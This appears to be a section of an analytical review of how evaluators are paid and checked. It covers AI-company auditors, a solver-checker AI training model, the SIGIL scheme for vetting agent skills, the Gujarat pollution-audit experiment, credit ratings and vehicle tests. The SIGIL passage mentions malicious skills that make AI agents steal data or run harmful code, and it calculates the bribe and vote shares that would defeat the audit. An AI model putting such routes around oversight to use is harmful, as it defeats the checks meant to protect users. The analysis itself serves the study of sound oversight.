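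Iossa and Legros mainly study laziness rather than bribery, but the arrangement also makes some bribes too expensive. A rival would lose 40 by buying a ruined forest, so a company with a bonus of 30 couldn't pay it enough to do so. Iossa and Legros point to a similar scheme in Argentina's electricity networks. Concessions last 95 years, but a majority of the shares goes up for bidding every ten years. An outsider that outbids the current owner pays the owner the amount it bid.

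The scheme works for forests because a healthy forest is worth more to both its next user and the public. But safety tests on an AI system can delay its release and make it less profitable, so a buyer might pay more for a less safe system. The idea that an evaluator should lose money if its finding is wrong applies better to insurers than to buyers.

### Private auditors for AI companies

In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) ask how a government should pay private auditors of AI companies if it cannot tell good auditors from bad ones. Their model has 50 auditors and 50 companies, and the government requires every company to work with an auditor.

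A high-quality auditor invests in tools and skilled staff and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a low-quality auditor catches none. After these costs, the high-quality auditor makes a loss of 1 per company and the low-quality one breaks even, so no auditor would choose to be high-quality without government money.

The companies race to bring a new AI capability to market. Those that skip safety work move faster but risk a disaster, and if an auditor catches a company skipping it, that company must slow to half the speed of a safe one. Each company sees how good its auditor is before deciding whether to do the safety work. It can always do the work, never do it, or do it only when its auditor is good.

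The government can offer auditors a bounty for every unsafe company they catch. The published paper calls these bounties "adversarial incentives", though an earlier version, *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023), called them "bounty incentives". Under the alternative, "vigilant incentives", the government pays every auditor in advance and takes the money back if it finds that the auditor missed an unsafe company. The table gives an auditor's profit per company with either payment set at 1.2, the figure used in most of the paper's results.

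| What companies do | Bounty, high-quality auditor | Bounty, low-quality auditor | Vigilant, high-quality auditor | Vigilant, low-quality auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, low quality is more profitable in every row. A larger bounty doesn't solve this. With a bounty of 2, a high-quality auditor would earn −1 + 0.6 × 2 = 0.2 if companies were always unsafe. But once companies saw that the auditor was good, they would behave safely, and the auditor would have nobody to catch. Auditors would then stop investing in quality, and companies would go back to being unsafe.

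The same difficulty appears in a model that Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) use to train two AI systems in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*. One system solves programming problems, and the other decides whether to check the answers. Suppose the checker gains 4 for catching an error and loses 1 for each check, with no further penalty for checking a correct answer. Checking breaks even when 75% of answers are correct, and above that level the checker prefers not to check. In equilibrium, a harsher penalty for the solver reduces checking but leaves the share of correct answers at 75%. Agarwal and colleagues therefore keep adjusting the rewards while the two systems learn.

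Vigilant incentives pay auditors for deterring unsafe behaviour as well as for catching it. When companies are safe only under a high-quality auditor, high-quality auditors earn 0.2 and low-quality auditors earn nothing. The payment has to exceed the extra cost of high quality, which is 1. If low-quality auditors also caught some unsafe companies, the payment would have to be higher, because they would keep the money more often.

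The first row of the table shows a weakness of vigilant incentives. If every company is safe whatever its auditor does, a low-quality auditor keeps the whole 1.2 and earns more than a good one. Auditors may then become complacent, which lets unsafe behaviour return. This is why some auditors in the model remain low-quality even where good ones would be useful.

Bova and colleagues find that auditing collapses if bounties make up 20% of the total payment, but not if they make up 10%. They warn that a reputation system could act as a hidden bounty if auditors won future work mainly by catching unsafe companies. They also expect bounties to tempt auditors to fake or exaggerate findings, particularly when companies behave safely.

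Vigilant incentives work only if the government can find out what auditors missed, and in the model it always does. If it discovered only a fraction q of the failures, a low-quality auditor would keep the payment the rest of the time, and the payment would have to exceed 1/q. That threshold is 2 if the government discovers half of the failures and 5 if it discovers a fifth. Bova and colleagues say that the government needs a strong capacity to monitor AI companies independently.

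The model also leaves out bribes and capture. At a payment of 1.2, a good auditor earns only 0.2 more than a bad one, so a company could undo the scheme with a side payment of slightly more than 0.2 per audit. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that, if the prize for reaching the market first is large, companies' rewards may outweigh anything the government offers. They argue that having many auditors would make capture harder, but do not model this.

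### What the evolutionary method can show

Bova and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, in which players imitate each other rather than work out the best strategy in advance. Occasionally, a player compares its profits with those of another player in its group and is likely to copy the other's strategy if it earned more. Very rarely, a player tries a new strategy at random. The researchers use the chance that each new strategy spreads to calculate how much of the time auditors and companies follow each combination of strategies over the long run.

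The evolutionary model is useful for testing whether good behaviour can last. It shows how auditors can drift back into complacency, whereas a standard analysis predicts that vigilant incentives will make them all choose high quality whenever doing so would deter companies.

The model cannot predict how long any of this would take or how many real auditors would be good. Auditing also becomes less effective when players copy successful strategies less reliably. Copying seems a reasonable description of many small firms trying things out, but Bova and colleagues concede that large AI companies may be more forward-looking. With 10 companies instead of 50, vigilant incentives deter less of the unsafe behaviour. Reducing the number of auditors to 10 makes no difference, but the model doesn't include competition between auditors for clients. Bova and colleagues expect that if it did, having fewer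 auditors would lower quality.

Bova and colleagues also compare private auditors with a government that inspects companies itself and catches unsafe ones just as often. Direct inspection prevents more unsafe behaviour, but it also slows companies down when the risks are low enough that speed is worth more than safety. Private auditors do better in those cases because they stop investing when they cannot change what companies do. But the basic model treats whatever gives the companies the highest total payoff as best for society, so it leaves out the public's losses, as the menu auction does. When they add harm to outsiders worth 20% of society's benefit from getting the technology early, excessive regulation becomes a much smaller concern.

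### Betting on the verdict

In *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills*, Shen, Feng and colleagues (2026) propose SIGIL, a system that vets "skills" for AI agents and applies rewards and penalties automatically. Skills are packages of instructions and software tools that agents can load, and malicious ones can make an agent steal data or run harmful code.

At least five auditors deposit digital tokens and vote on whether a skill is safe. Each vote counts in proportion to the auditor's reputation, which starts at 100 and can reach 1,000. The system approves a skill if at least 60% of the weighted vote is for "safe". In the paper's simulation, an auditor with full reputation earns 0.56 tokens for voting with the majority and loses 1.12 for voting with the minority. If a later review finds that an approved skill was malicious, the auditors who approved it lose another 1.12 each, and those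 who voted against it share 40% of these later penalties.

Shen and colleagues report that honest auditing is the only equilibrium. Their proof assumes that the other auditors are honest and that a bribe is always smaller than the penalty. An auditor with full reputation who lies gives up 0.56 and loses 1.12, so a bribe of more than 1.68 would make lying profitable. A criminal who expects to steal thousands of dollars with a malicious skill might well offer more.

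Shen and colleagues also simulated 600 rounds with 15 honest and 5 malicious auditors. The honest auditors started with 100 tokens and finished with about 189, while those who voted wrongly 70% of the time lost everything. But the malicious auditors received no bribes, so the simulation shows only that auditors lose tokens by lying when nobody pays them to.

An auditor who expects the rest of the committee to lie may also earn more by lying. Suppose the other four all vote to approve a malicious skill. The fifth earns 0.56 by joining them and loses 1.12 by telling the truth. If a later review exposes the skill, the honest auditor receives 1.79 from the others' penalties. Leaving reputation aside, telling the truth earns more than lying only if the chance of exposure is above about 58%.

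Shen and colleagues tested penalties of different sizes. When the penalty was 1.5 times the basic reward, auditors who were right only 65% of the time could still make a profit. When it was 4 times the reward, auditors who were right 80% of the time lost money, which could drive away useful auditors. They chose a penalty of twice the reward, so an auditor with full reputation breaks even if it is right two-thirds of the time. A newcomer faces the same penalty but earns only a tenth of the reward, so at first it has to be right about 95% of the time to break even.

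The low starting reputation is meant to stop attackers from flooding the committee with fake auditors, and it does this well in the paper's tests. But it also concentrates votes among a few auditors. Honest auditors in the simulation reached a reputation of about 745. If one of them served with four newcomers, it would hold 745 of the 1,145 votes, or 65%, so bribing that auditor alone would be enough to get a malicious skill approved.

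## What happened when plants in Gujarat stopped choosing and paying their auditors?

The models predict that reports will be more accurate if the audited party can no longer choose, pay or replace its evaluator and someone else checks the evaluator's work. Duflo and colleagues worked with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state's environmental regulator, to test this on working factories in 2009 and 2010.

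### Strict rules and cheap audits

Under the court's 1996 scheme, an auditor visited each of the more polluting plants for about a day in each of three seasons and measured its air and water pollution. Besides recertification and the three-year limit, the scheme required each audit team to have four people with scientific or engineering degrees and to audit at most 15 plants a year. If the board found a report inaccurate, it could also decertify the auditor and void its reports on other plants.

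Losing every client at once is a heavy penalty, but it deters false reporting only if someone checks for it. The board thought the audits were too unreliable to act on, so its staff reviewed them mostly as a formality.

Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), and plants under the old system paid about 24,000 on average. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a separate report for one of the study's funders, put the cost of a proper audit at 20,000 to 40,000 rupees. Audits of textile plants, which made up most of the sample, were at the top of that range. At the prices plants paid, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

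The report to the funder describes this market in terms close to those of a menu auction with one payer. The plant offers payments that can depend on the audit report, and the auditor picks the report that benefits it most, counting money and reputation. Many of the auditors the board considered most reputable had scaled back or closed their auditing businesses because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit. The strict laboratory in the earlier example lost its clients in the same way.

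Manufacturers disliked the scheme too. They asked the Gujarat High Court to end it, complaining that the board never acted on the reports. In 2010 the court refused and ordered the board to act on them, according to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016).

### The new arrangement

The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240, the control group, under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

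1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. This covered the average cost of an honest audit and left a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the readings, without warning the plant. These colleges never audited plants of this class, so they were not competing with the auditors they checked.
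4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The treated plants could no longer choose, pay or renew their auditors. They kept some control over access, because auditors still arranged visits in advance and a plant could run its filters on the day of the visit.

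### What the auditors reported

At the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked a sample of control plants, whose auditors did not know this might happen. Auditors reported that 7% of the control plants exceeded the dust limit, while the back-checks found that 59% did.

In the table, "just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of it. The figures for all pollutants are approximate.

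| | Control plants | Treated plants |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just under the limit, auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just under the limit, back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants, readings within the limit, auditors | 85% | 67% |
| All pollutants, readings within the limit, back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| **Readings falsely reported as within the limit** | **29%** | **5%** |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some misreporting continued, since auditors of plants under the new rules still reported far more dust readings just below the limit than the back-checks found.

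The auditors' readings bunched under the limit, but the back-checks did not. Both would have bunched there if the cause were innocent, for example if plants had cleaned up just enough to comply or the regulator had set the limit where most plants could meet it. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors found it cheaper to report a narrow pass by default than to measure and document a very low reading.

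Some of the gap between audits and back-checks may have arisen because plants cleaned up for the auditor's visit, rather than because auditors lied. That would not explain why the gap shrank under the new rules, since auditors in both groups announced their visits. If anything, treated plants had more reason to clean up beforehand, because they could no longer count on a lenient auditor.

### The same auditors under two sets of rules

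The researchers invited all of the board's certified auditors for this class of plant to work under the new rules, and more volunteered than they needed. If the volunteers had all been honest firms, reports on plants under the new rules would have been more accurate without any auditor changing its behaviour. A statewide reform would then have improved accuracy less than the experiment did, because it would have had to use the other firms as well.

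However, 9 of the 42 firms in the first year and 15 of the 34 in the second audited both treated and control plants. Duflo and colleagues found that, within the same firm, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at treated plants than at control plants. Across all firms, the difference was 15 points. Each firm had the same owners and laboratories for both groups of plants, so neither better auditors nor more money in the firm's account can explain the result.

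A stricter comparison is less conclusive. It measures how far each firm's readings fell short of the back-checks, which accounts for any real change in pollution. The shortfall was 0.30 standard deviations in the control group, and the new rules narrowed it by 0.21 across all firms. Within firms they narrowed it by 0.15, but with so few back-checks, a difference that large could arise by chance about one time in eight.

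These results are more informative about deliberate misreporting than about unconscious bias. An auditor cannot sincerely believe a reading they never took, and measuring dust leaves less room for self-deception than judging a company's accounts.

### Cleaner plants, but mostly the dirtiest ones

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at treated plants than at control plants. J-PAL, the research centre that helped run the experiment, gives the reduction as 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

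The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly those far above it. The board's penalties probably explain this, since a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. When the board's own inspectors found a plant at up to 1.5 times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with more than 70% when a plant was above ten times the limit.

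A regulator without such penalties might get equally accurate reports but no reduction in pollution. The Gujarat board had disconnected the utilities of about one in ten plants in the sample in the year before the experiment, and few evaluators report to a body with that power.

The size of the fall in pollution also depends on a few control plants with extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue against capping, because those plants had long records of violations and other samples from them were also very dirty.

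It is less clear whether the reform was worth its cost. Duflo and colleagues estimate a cost of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of about $7,300. However, they valued the cleaner air and water using pollution charges from China and Colombia, and they did not fully count what plants spent on cleaning up. In their report to the funder, they acknowledge that the true net benefit could be zero.

### Which of the four changes mattered?

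The experiment cannot show how much each change mattered, because every treated plant got all of them at once. Nobody knows, for example, what would have happened if the central pool had paid the auditors while the plants still chose them. Duflo and colleagues expected that version to fail, since plants could still pick a lenient auditor, and they had too few plants to test each change separately.

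The higher fee probably had little effect on its own. Auditors received about 21,000 rupees more than the usual price, but doing the work properly cost them about 26,000 more than skipping it. As long as nobody checked, an auditor who took the new fee and invented the readings would have made more money than an honest one.

Some evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped. Reported pollution at treated plants had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to control plants, when the bonus began. But the researchers also reassigned auditors that year and showed them how the bonus formula would have scored their earlier readings. Either change could have contributed to the jump.

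Back-checks alone may also have made reports more accurate. After surprise checks began at control plants, audit firms that had recently had one control client checked reported more accurately on their other control plants. Those plants still chose and paid their auditors, so checking may help even under that arrangement, though the evidence is tentative.

Two years is also a short time for plants to find ways around a new system. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results might weaken if back-checkers began to collude with auditors. About 30% of plants in both groups filed no audit in a typical year, a problem that better incentives for auditors can't fix. The dirtiest plants may have had the most reason not to file.

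### A separate trial of extra inspections

The same researchers tested whether the board could reduce pollution by visiting plants more often. Recently retired board staff made extra inspections at a random half of 961 plants, some of which were also in the audit experiment. The pollution results above use only plants without extra inspections. Visits rose from 1.4 to 3.1 a year. In the preliminary results that Duflo and colleagues gave their funder, the board cited the plants with extra inspections more than twice as often as the others, but it did not impose significantly more of its costly penalties. Pollution fell by 0.10 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance.

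That estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could have been as large as the audit reform's. So the two trials do not establish that improving audits works better than adding inspections.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) attributes the weak result to how the extra visits were distributed. When the board chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year but might make ten visits to those it expected to be dirtiest. The extra inspections were assigned to plants at random and found fewer extreme violators. In the paper's model, inspections targeted by the board reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

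Random assignment stopped plants that wanted a lenient report from choosing their auditors. Random inspections meant that the regulator no longer decided which plants to inspect, even though it already had some idea where the worst pollution was. Duflo and colleagues found, however, that its information was still poor.

### What Gujarat adopted

The board's leaders approved a reform in 2012 and put it into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study. The reform included random assignment, a predetermined fee and back-checks by academic auditors. Since March 2015, software has matched auditors with plants across the state, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits whom.

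Plants still pay for their audits, at a fixed price, so J-PAL's press release *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* describes the changes as part of what the experiment tested. The researchers' three recommendations to the board had not included accuracy pay. Gujarat's version could work, since in the earlier example of two laboratories, assignment alone made both strict even though the factories kept paying. But no evaluation of the statewide scheme seems to have been published.

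India's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), later examined 26 environmental audits from 2017 to 2019. Its 2022 chapter, *Other important issues*, lists mismatches between the auditors' air readings and those from the board's inspections and continuous monitors. Only six of the 26 reports gave a plant's total air emissions, and five of those totals were wrong. The board had not raised the missing figures with the auditors, and it did not publish the reports.

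A mismatch does not prove that an auditor lied, and the state auditor did not examine the random assignment or the back-checks. Many of the plants it looked at were power stations, refineries and cement works, unlike the small textile plants in the experiment. Accurate reports deter polluters only if someone acts on them, and in 2018 the state abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts.

In August 2025 the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national audit rules. One rule requires random assignment of auditors, but another lets a project's owner assign an audit, and it is unclear how the two fit together. The rules bar auditors from having other financial ties to the projects they audit, and leave the amount and method of payment to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) quotes Debadityo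 Sinha, climate and ecosystems lead at Vidhi Legal, who fears that the new agency that certifies auditors could itself give in to pressure from industry or government.

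## What do credit ratings, company audits and vehicle inspections show?

Experiments like the one in Gujarat are rare, but researchers have studied other markets when mainly one thing changed, such as who paid a rating agency or how many testing stations a town had. These studies are less conclusive than a randomized experiment because something else may have changed at the same time.

### When Standard & Poor's started charging issuers

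Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds from the 1970s. While S&P charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A general improvement in bond quality cannot explain this, because it would have raised Moody's ratings too.

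In a summary of the study, Jiang and colleagues (2011) report that ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a category. This lowered the interest on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved the issuer $51,000 a year at 1974 prices. The effect was small and appeared only on bonds that probably brought S&P higher fees and on bonds of lower credit quality, where the agency or the issuer had most to gain.

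The study's main weakness is that higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same period and found that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults after they started charging issuers. Issuers that pay an agency may give it confidential information, so S&P's earlier ratings may have been too low. Better information does not obviously explain why only some ratings rose, though S&P may have learned most from the clients that paid it most.

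### The growth of Fitch

For most of the 20th century, Moody's and S&P had little competition. Then Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, and *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses those differences to study how Moody's and S&P responded.

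When Fitch's share of an industry's ratings rose by 14 percentage points, Moody's and S&P rated about one firm in five a notch higher, for example A instead of A−. The estimate fell to one in nine when Becker and Milbourn compared each firm only with itself over time and allowed for changes in its finances.

The ratings also became less informative. In one calculation, when Fitch's share was low, firms with "junk" ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms with safer ratings, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high. Bond prices followed the ratings less closely too.

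Ratings shopping is an unlikely cause, because Moody's and S&P rate almost every publicly issued American corporate bond whether or not the issuer pays. Becker and Milbourn think it more likely that competition left the older agencies with less future profit to lose by being careless. Strausz's model of certifiers that share a market predicts the same effect.

However, Fitch did not enter industries at random, and it may have grown fastest where ratings were about to rise or defaults were becoming harder to predict. Becker and Milbourn found no link between Fitch's growth in an industry and that industry's profits or borrowing. They also got similar results when they replaced Fitch's actual share with a forecast based on its share in 1995. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) used a different method to control for unobserved differences between industries, and found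 no sign that competition had inflated ratings.

### The ratings failure of 2008

The worst rating failures in the financial crisis involved collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), not corporate bonds. A CDO pools loans or bonds and divides the income into layers called tranches. The top tranche has first claim on the income, so it can deserve the highest rating, AAA, even if the pool is risky. Arrangers want that tranche to be as large as possible because investors accept the lowest interest on AAA debt.

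Benmelech's *The Credit Rating Crisis* reports more than 2,000 downgrades of complex securities in November 2007, including 500 tranches that fell by more than ten notches. More than 11,000 of the downgrades in 2007 and 2008 were of securities once rated AAA. The published version, *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009), attributes 42% of the losses that financial institutions wrote off to CDOs built from other asset-backed securities.

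A rating agency can be badly wrong without favouring its clients, for example if it expects house prices to keep rising. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, separated error from favouritism by comparing one leading agency's ratings of 916 CDOs with the output of its own model. If the agency had only made a bad forecast, its ratings should still have matched its model.

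Instead, the agency often made the AAA tranche larger than the model supported. In a draft with the same title, Griffin and Tang (2009) report that 84% of the adjustments were upward and that the average adjustment added 12.1 percentage points to the AAA share. The increases were largest for the weakest CDOs. In the weakest fifth of the sample, the model supported an AAA share of 42.6% and the agency granted 69.4%. In the strongest fifth, the model's figure was already about 85% and the agency hardly changed it.

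Neither the experience of a CDO's managers nor protections such as insurance explained the adjustments, and CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely. Until April 2007, the agency also applied its looser AA standard for default risk to 91.2% of the CDOs it rated AAA. If it had followed its model and its published standard, the average AAA tranche would have been rated BBB, three categories lower. The draft estimates that this would have cut the value of the 916 CDOs by $86 billion.

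The arrangers were in a strong position to bargain. They had free copies of the agencies' software, so they often knew the model's likely result before they asked for a rating. If they could not agree with one agency, they could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another.

Even so, the study cannot prove that payment caused the adjustments. It covers one agency and only CDOs whose issuers paid for the ratings, so it has no comparison group with a different payer. The analysts may have believed their adjustments were right. The SEC examined more than two million emails from rating agencies, but Griffin and Tang describe the evidence of misconduct as mainly a few embarrassing messages.

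A later paper by Griffin and Tang, cited by Duflo and colleagues, adds to the evidence for commercial pressure. It compared two teams within a single agency. The team that monitored existing CDOs was more accurate than the team that rated new ones and dealt with the business side, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades.

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that agencies made larger upward adjustments when a rival was more lenient. AAA tranches with two ratings also defaulted more often than those with one. If issuers had mainly been shopping for the best rating, the tranches with one rating should have done worse, because a second agency had probably refused them an AAA. However, Benmelech found that tranches with one rating were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008. Issuers may have shopped for ratings and agencies may also have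 lowered their standards to match each other, but a rule that makes agencies publish every rating they produce would address only the shopping.

### A rival that investors pay

Fitch charged issuers, as Moody's and S&P did, but Egan-Jones, a much smaller agency, charges investors. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?*, studied what happened to S&P's ratings of a company after Egan-Jones began to rate it too.

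S&P's ratings improved, becoming three times more responsive to changes in credit risk in a sample of 588 firms between 1999 and 2011, according to CFA Institute's digest of the paper (2014). Share or bond prices also reacted more strongly to S&P's downgrades, which suggests that the downgrades contained more new information. S&P seems to have responded only when Egan-Jones gave the lower rating. This makes sense if S&P feared looking too generous beside a rival that did not depend on issuers.

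Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover and when. It may have picked companies attracting more attention from investors, in which case S&P might have watched them more closely anyway. But S&P responded only to lower ratings, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation.

Having investors pay for ratings does not by itself make them better. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones, which investors pay, with each of the three large agencies, which charge issuers. S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while Fitch's were more lenient and no more accurate. Differences between agencies that charge issuers can therefore matter as much as who pays.

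Investors also have a stake in ratings, since a fund that already owns a bond loses money if its rating falls. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which participants' ratings leaned towards what suited the client's position. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. Egan-Jones may have improved S&P's ratings because it had a different bias from S&P, rather than no bias.

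### Vehicle tests

In many places, private garages decide whether a car's emissions are low enough for it to stay on the road. Owners choose the garage and pay for the test, and most want a pass more than an accurate result. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 facilities in New York State. These garages could not compete on the price of a test, but a customer's future repairs could be worth thousands of dollars a year to them.

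Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. New garages, which had few regular customers, responded most strongly to competition. The effect was also larger for older cars, whose results were easiest to manipulate. Mechanics could temporarily alter an older car to pass the exhaust test or test a different car in its place, whereas newer cars had a computer that recorded faults. If garages with more competitors had simply served cleaner cars, there would be no obvious reason for the effect to differ between older and newer cars.

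*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) estimates that another garage within 0.2 miles changes the pass rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, in a market where 93% of cars passed. The study's main limitation is that nobody retested the cars, so it infers leniency from pass rates.

Even so, cheating may have been common. Bennett and colleagues cite studies from California, Mexico and New York estimating that 20% to 50% of cars that should fail get a fraudulent pass. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that when a state tightened its limits, more than half of the cars that the new limits should have put at risk of failing passed immediately.

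Barahona and colleagues argue that New York already had so many garages that one more made little difference. Chile was a better place to test the effect of competition, because its government decides how many inspection firms may operate in each local market, and about half the markets in their sample had only one. They used 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old to study what happened when the government let a competitor enter.

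Pass rates at the existing firms rose by nearly 10 percentage points overall. The emissions pass rate rose from 90% to about 95%, which cut failures by about half. The increase was largest where one firm had been operating alone, and further competitors added less. Firms became more lenient at least six months before the new competitor opened, perhaps to build a reputation for easy passes. Applying Bennett and colleagues' method to Santiago, where several firms compete, showed almost no effect, as in New York.

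Fine-particle pollution rose by about 20% in markets that gained a competitor. There are two reasons to be cautious about this figure. The government mainly added firms where the number of vehicles was growing, so extra traffic may account for part of the increase. And a California study that Barahona and colleagues cite found that repairs after failed tests had no measurable effect on air quality.

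Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each market to one firm, chosen through a competitive tender. If that is politically impossible, they suggest assigning drivers to stations and letting them trade their assignments. Under either system, a station could no longer win a driver from a rival by being lenient.

### Factories that pay for their own audits

Clothing and electronics brands often hire auditors to check for child labour, blocked fire exits and other violations at their suppliers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) uses records of 16,795 audits by one of the world's largest supplier-auditing firms. The audits covered 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009.

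The brand paid for some audits, and the factory or its agent paid for others. When the factory or its agent paid, audits reported 8% fewer violations than other audits of the same factory, an average of 5.9 instead of 6.5. Because the brand nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, this study comes closer than most to isolating the effect of payment, which was modest.

Other features of the audit mattered about as much. Teams reported 4% fewer violations if a member had visited the factory before, and mixed-gender teams reported 7% more than all-male teams. Auditors with more training found more violations. All of these differences could arise without auditors protecting a fee, and some fit the gradual drift that Moore and colleagues describe.

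Short and colleagues had no second inspection to show how many violations each factory really had. A factory might also have prepared more carefully for an audit it was paying for. And it is hard to tell from a count of violations how serious the missing ones were. In 2012, weeks after auditors certified working conditions at a factory in Pakistan, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked emergency exits and barred windows.

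### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Company audits are harder to study because almost every company chooses and pays its own auditor, so there are few other arrangements to compare. The best-known failure is Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. A jury convicted Andersen in 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and the firm gave up auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained.

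Enron's fees made up less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. By DeAngelo's reasoning, Andersen should have been willing to lose Enron to protect its business with other clients. But Enron was far more important to the Houston partners who handled its account, and they made many of the decisions. A firm's size may do little to keep it honest if the people who write its reports have their own income at stake.

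The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from doing much of their consulting for companies they audit. It also made a committee of independent directors, instead of the company's managers, responsible for hiring the auditor. The act created a nonprofit oversight body that decides who may audit public companies, and that investigates and fines auditors.

The audited company still chooses and pays its auditor under the act. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the SEC testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but the act did not require it. The act also did not reform credit rating agencies. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* says the limits on consulting seem to have worked so far for auditors, but describes the rating agencies' other income as a continuing source of conflict. In 2015 Moody's earned $2.3 billion from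 ratings and $1.2 billion from other services.

The evidence that consulting fees made auditors lenient is mixed. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no link between going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a company may not survive, and the fees that companies paid their auditors, whether for audits or for other services. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found more signs that managers had adjusted their reported profits at companies that paid their auditors for other services.

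Both results can be right. An auditor that fails to warn about a company in obvious trouble can expect lawsuits within a year or two, whereas a slightly generous estimate of profits may never attract attention. The finding about going-concern opinions is therefore most informative about cases where leniency is dangerous for the auditor. It also cannot show whether auditors would warn more often if someone else paid them, since every company in the sample paid its own auditor.

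### Carbon offsets

A carbon offset is a credit for reducing emissions, which the buyer can count against its own emissions. For example, a landowner might sell credits for leaving a forest standing. Duflo and colleagues list offset verification among the markets where the audited party chooses and pays the auditor. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Coglianese and Giles argued that auditors chosen and paid this way cannot be relied on to fix the problems with offsets.

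Offsets are also hard to audit because the credit depends on what would have happened without the project, such as how many trees the landowner would have felled. Back-checks by a second auditor, like those in Gujarat, could expose false measurements of the forest, but not a generous guess about the felling, which nobody can measure.

### Where bias is smaller

The table compares these markets. The last column mixes different measures, so it gives only a rough idea of the size of the bias.

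| Market | When errors come to light | What a lenient evaluator risks | Number of evaluators | True value to check against | Evidence of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate bonds | Often after many years | Investors' trust, and lawsuits | Three large agencies | Defaults, bond prices and public accounts | Ratings up by a fifth of a category when issuers paid |
| CDOs | After a few years, many at once | Investors' trust, and lawsuits | Three large agencies | Defaults, but little public data beforehand | AAA instead of BBB on average |
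| Company accounts | When a company fails, or never | Lawsuits, fines and loss of clients | A few large firms | Partial, since many figures are estimates | Mixed |
| Vehicle tests | Rarely | Its licence or concession | From one per market in Chile to thousands in New York | Yes, by retesting the car | Half of emissions failures gone after a competitor entered in Chile |
| Supplier factories | Sometimes only after an accident | The brands' business | Several competing firms | Partial, through a second audit | 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid |
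| Carbon offsets | Perhaps never | Its accreditation | Several competing firms | No, because it depends on what would have happened | No comparable estimate |

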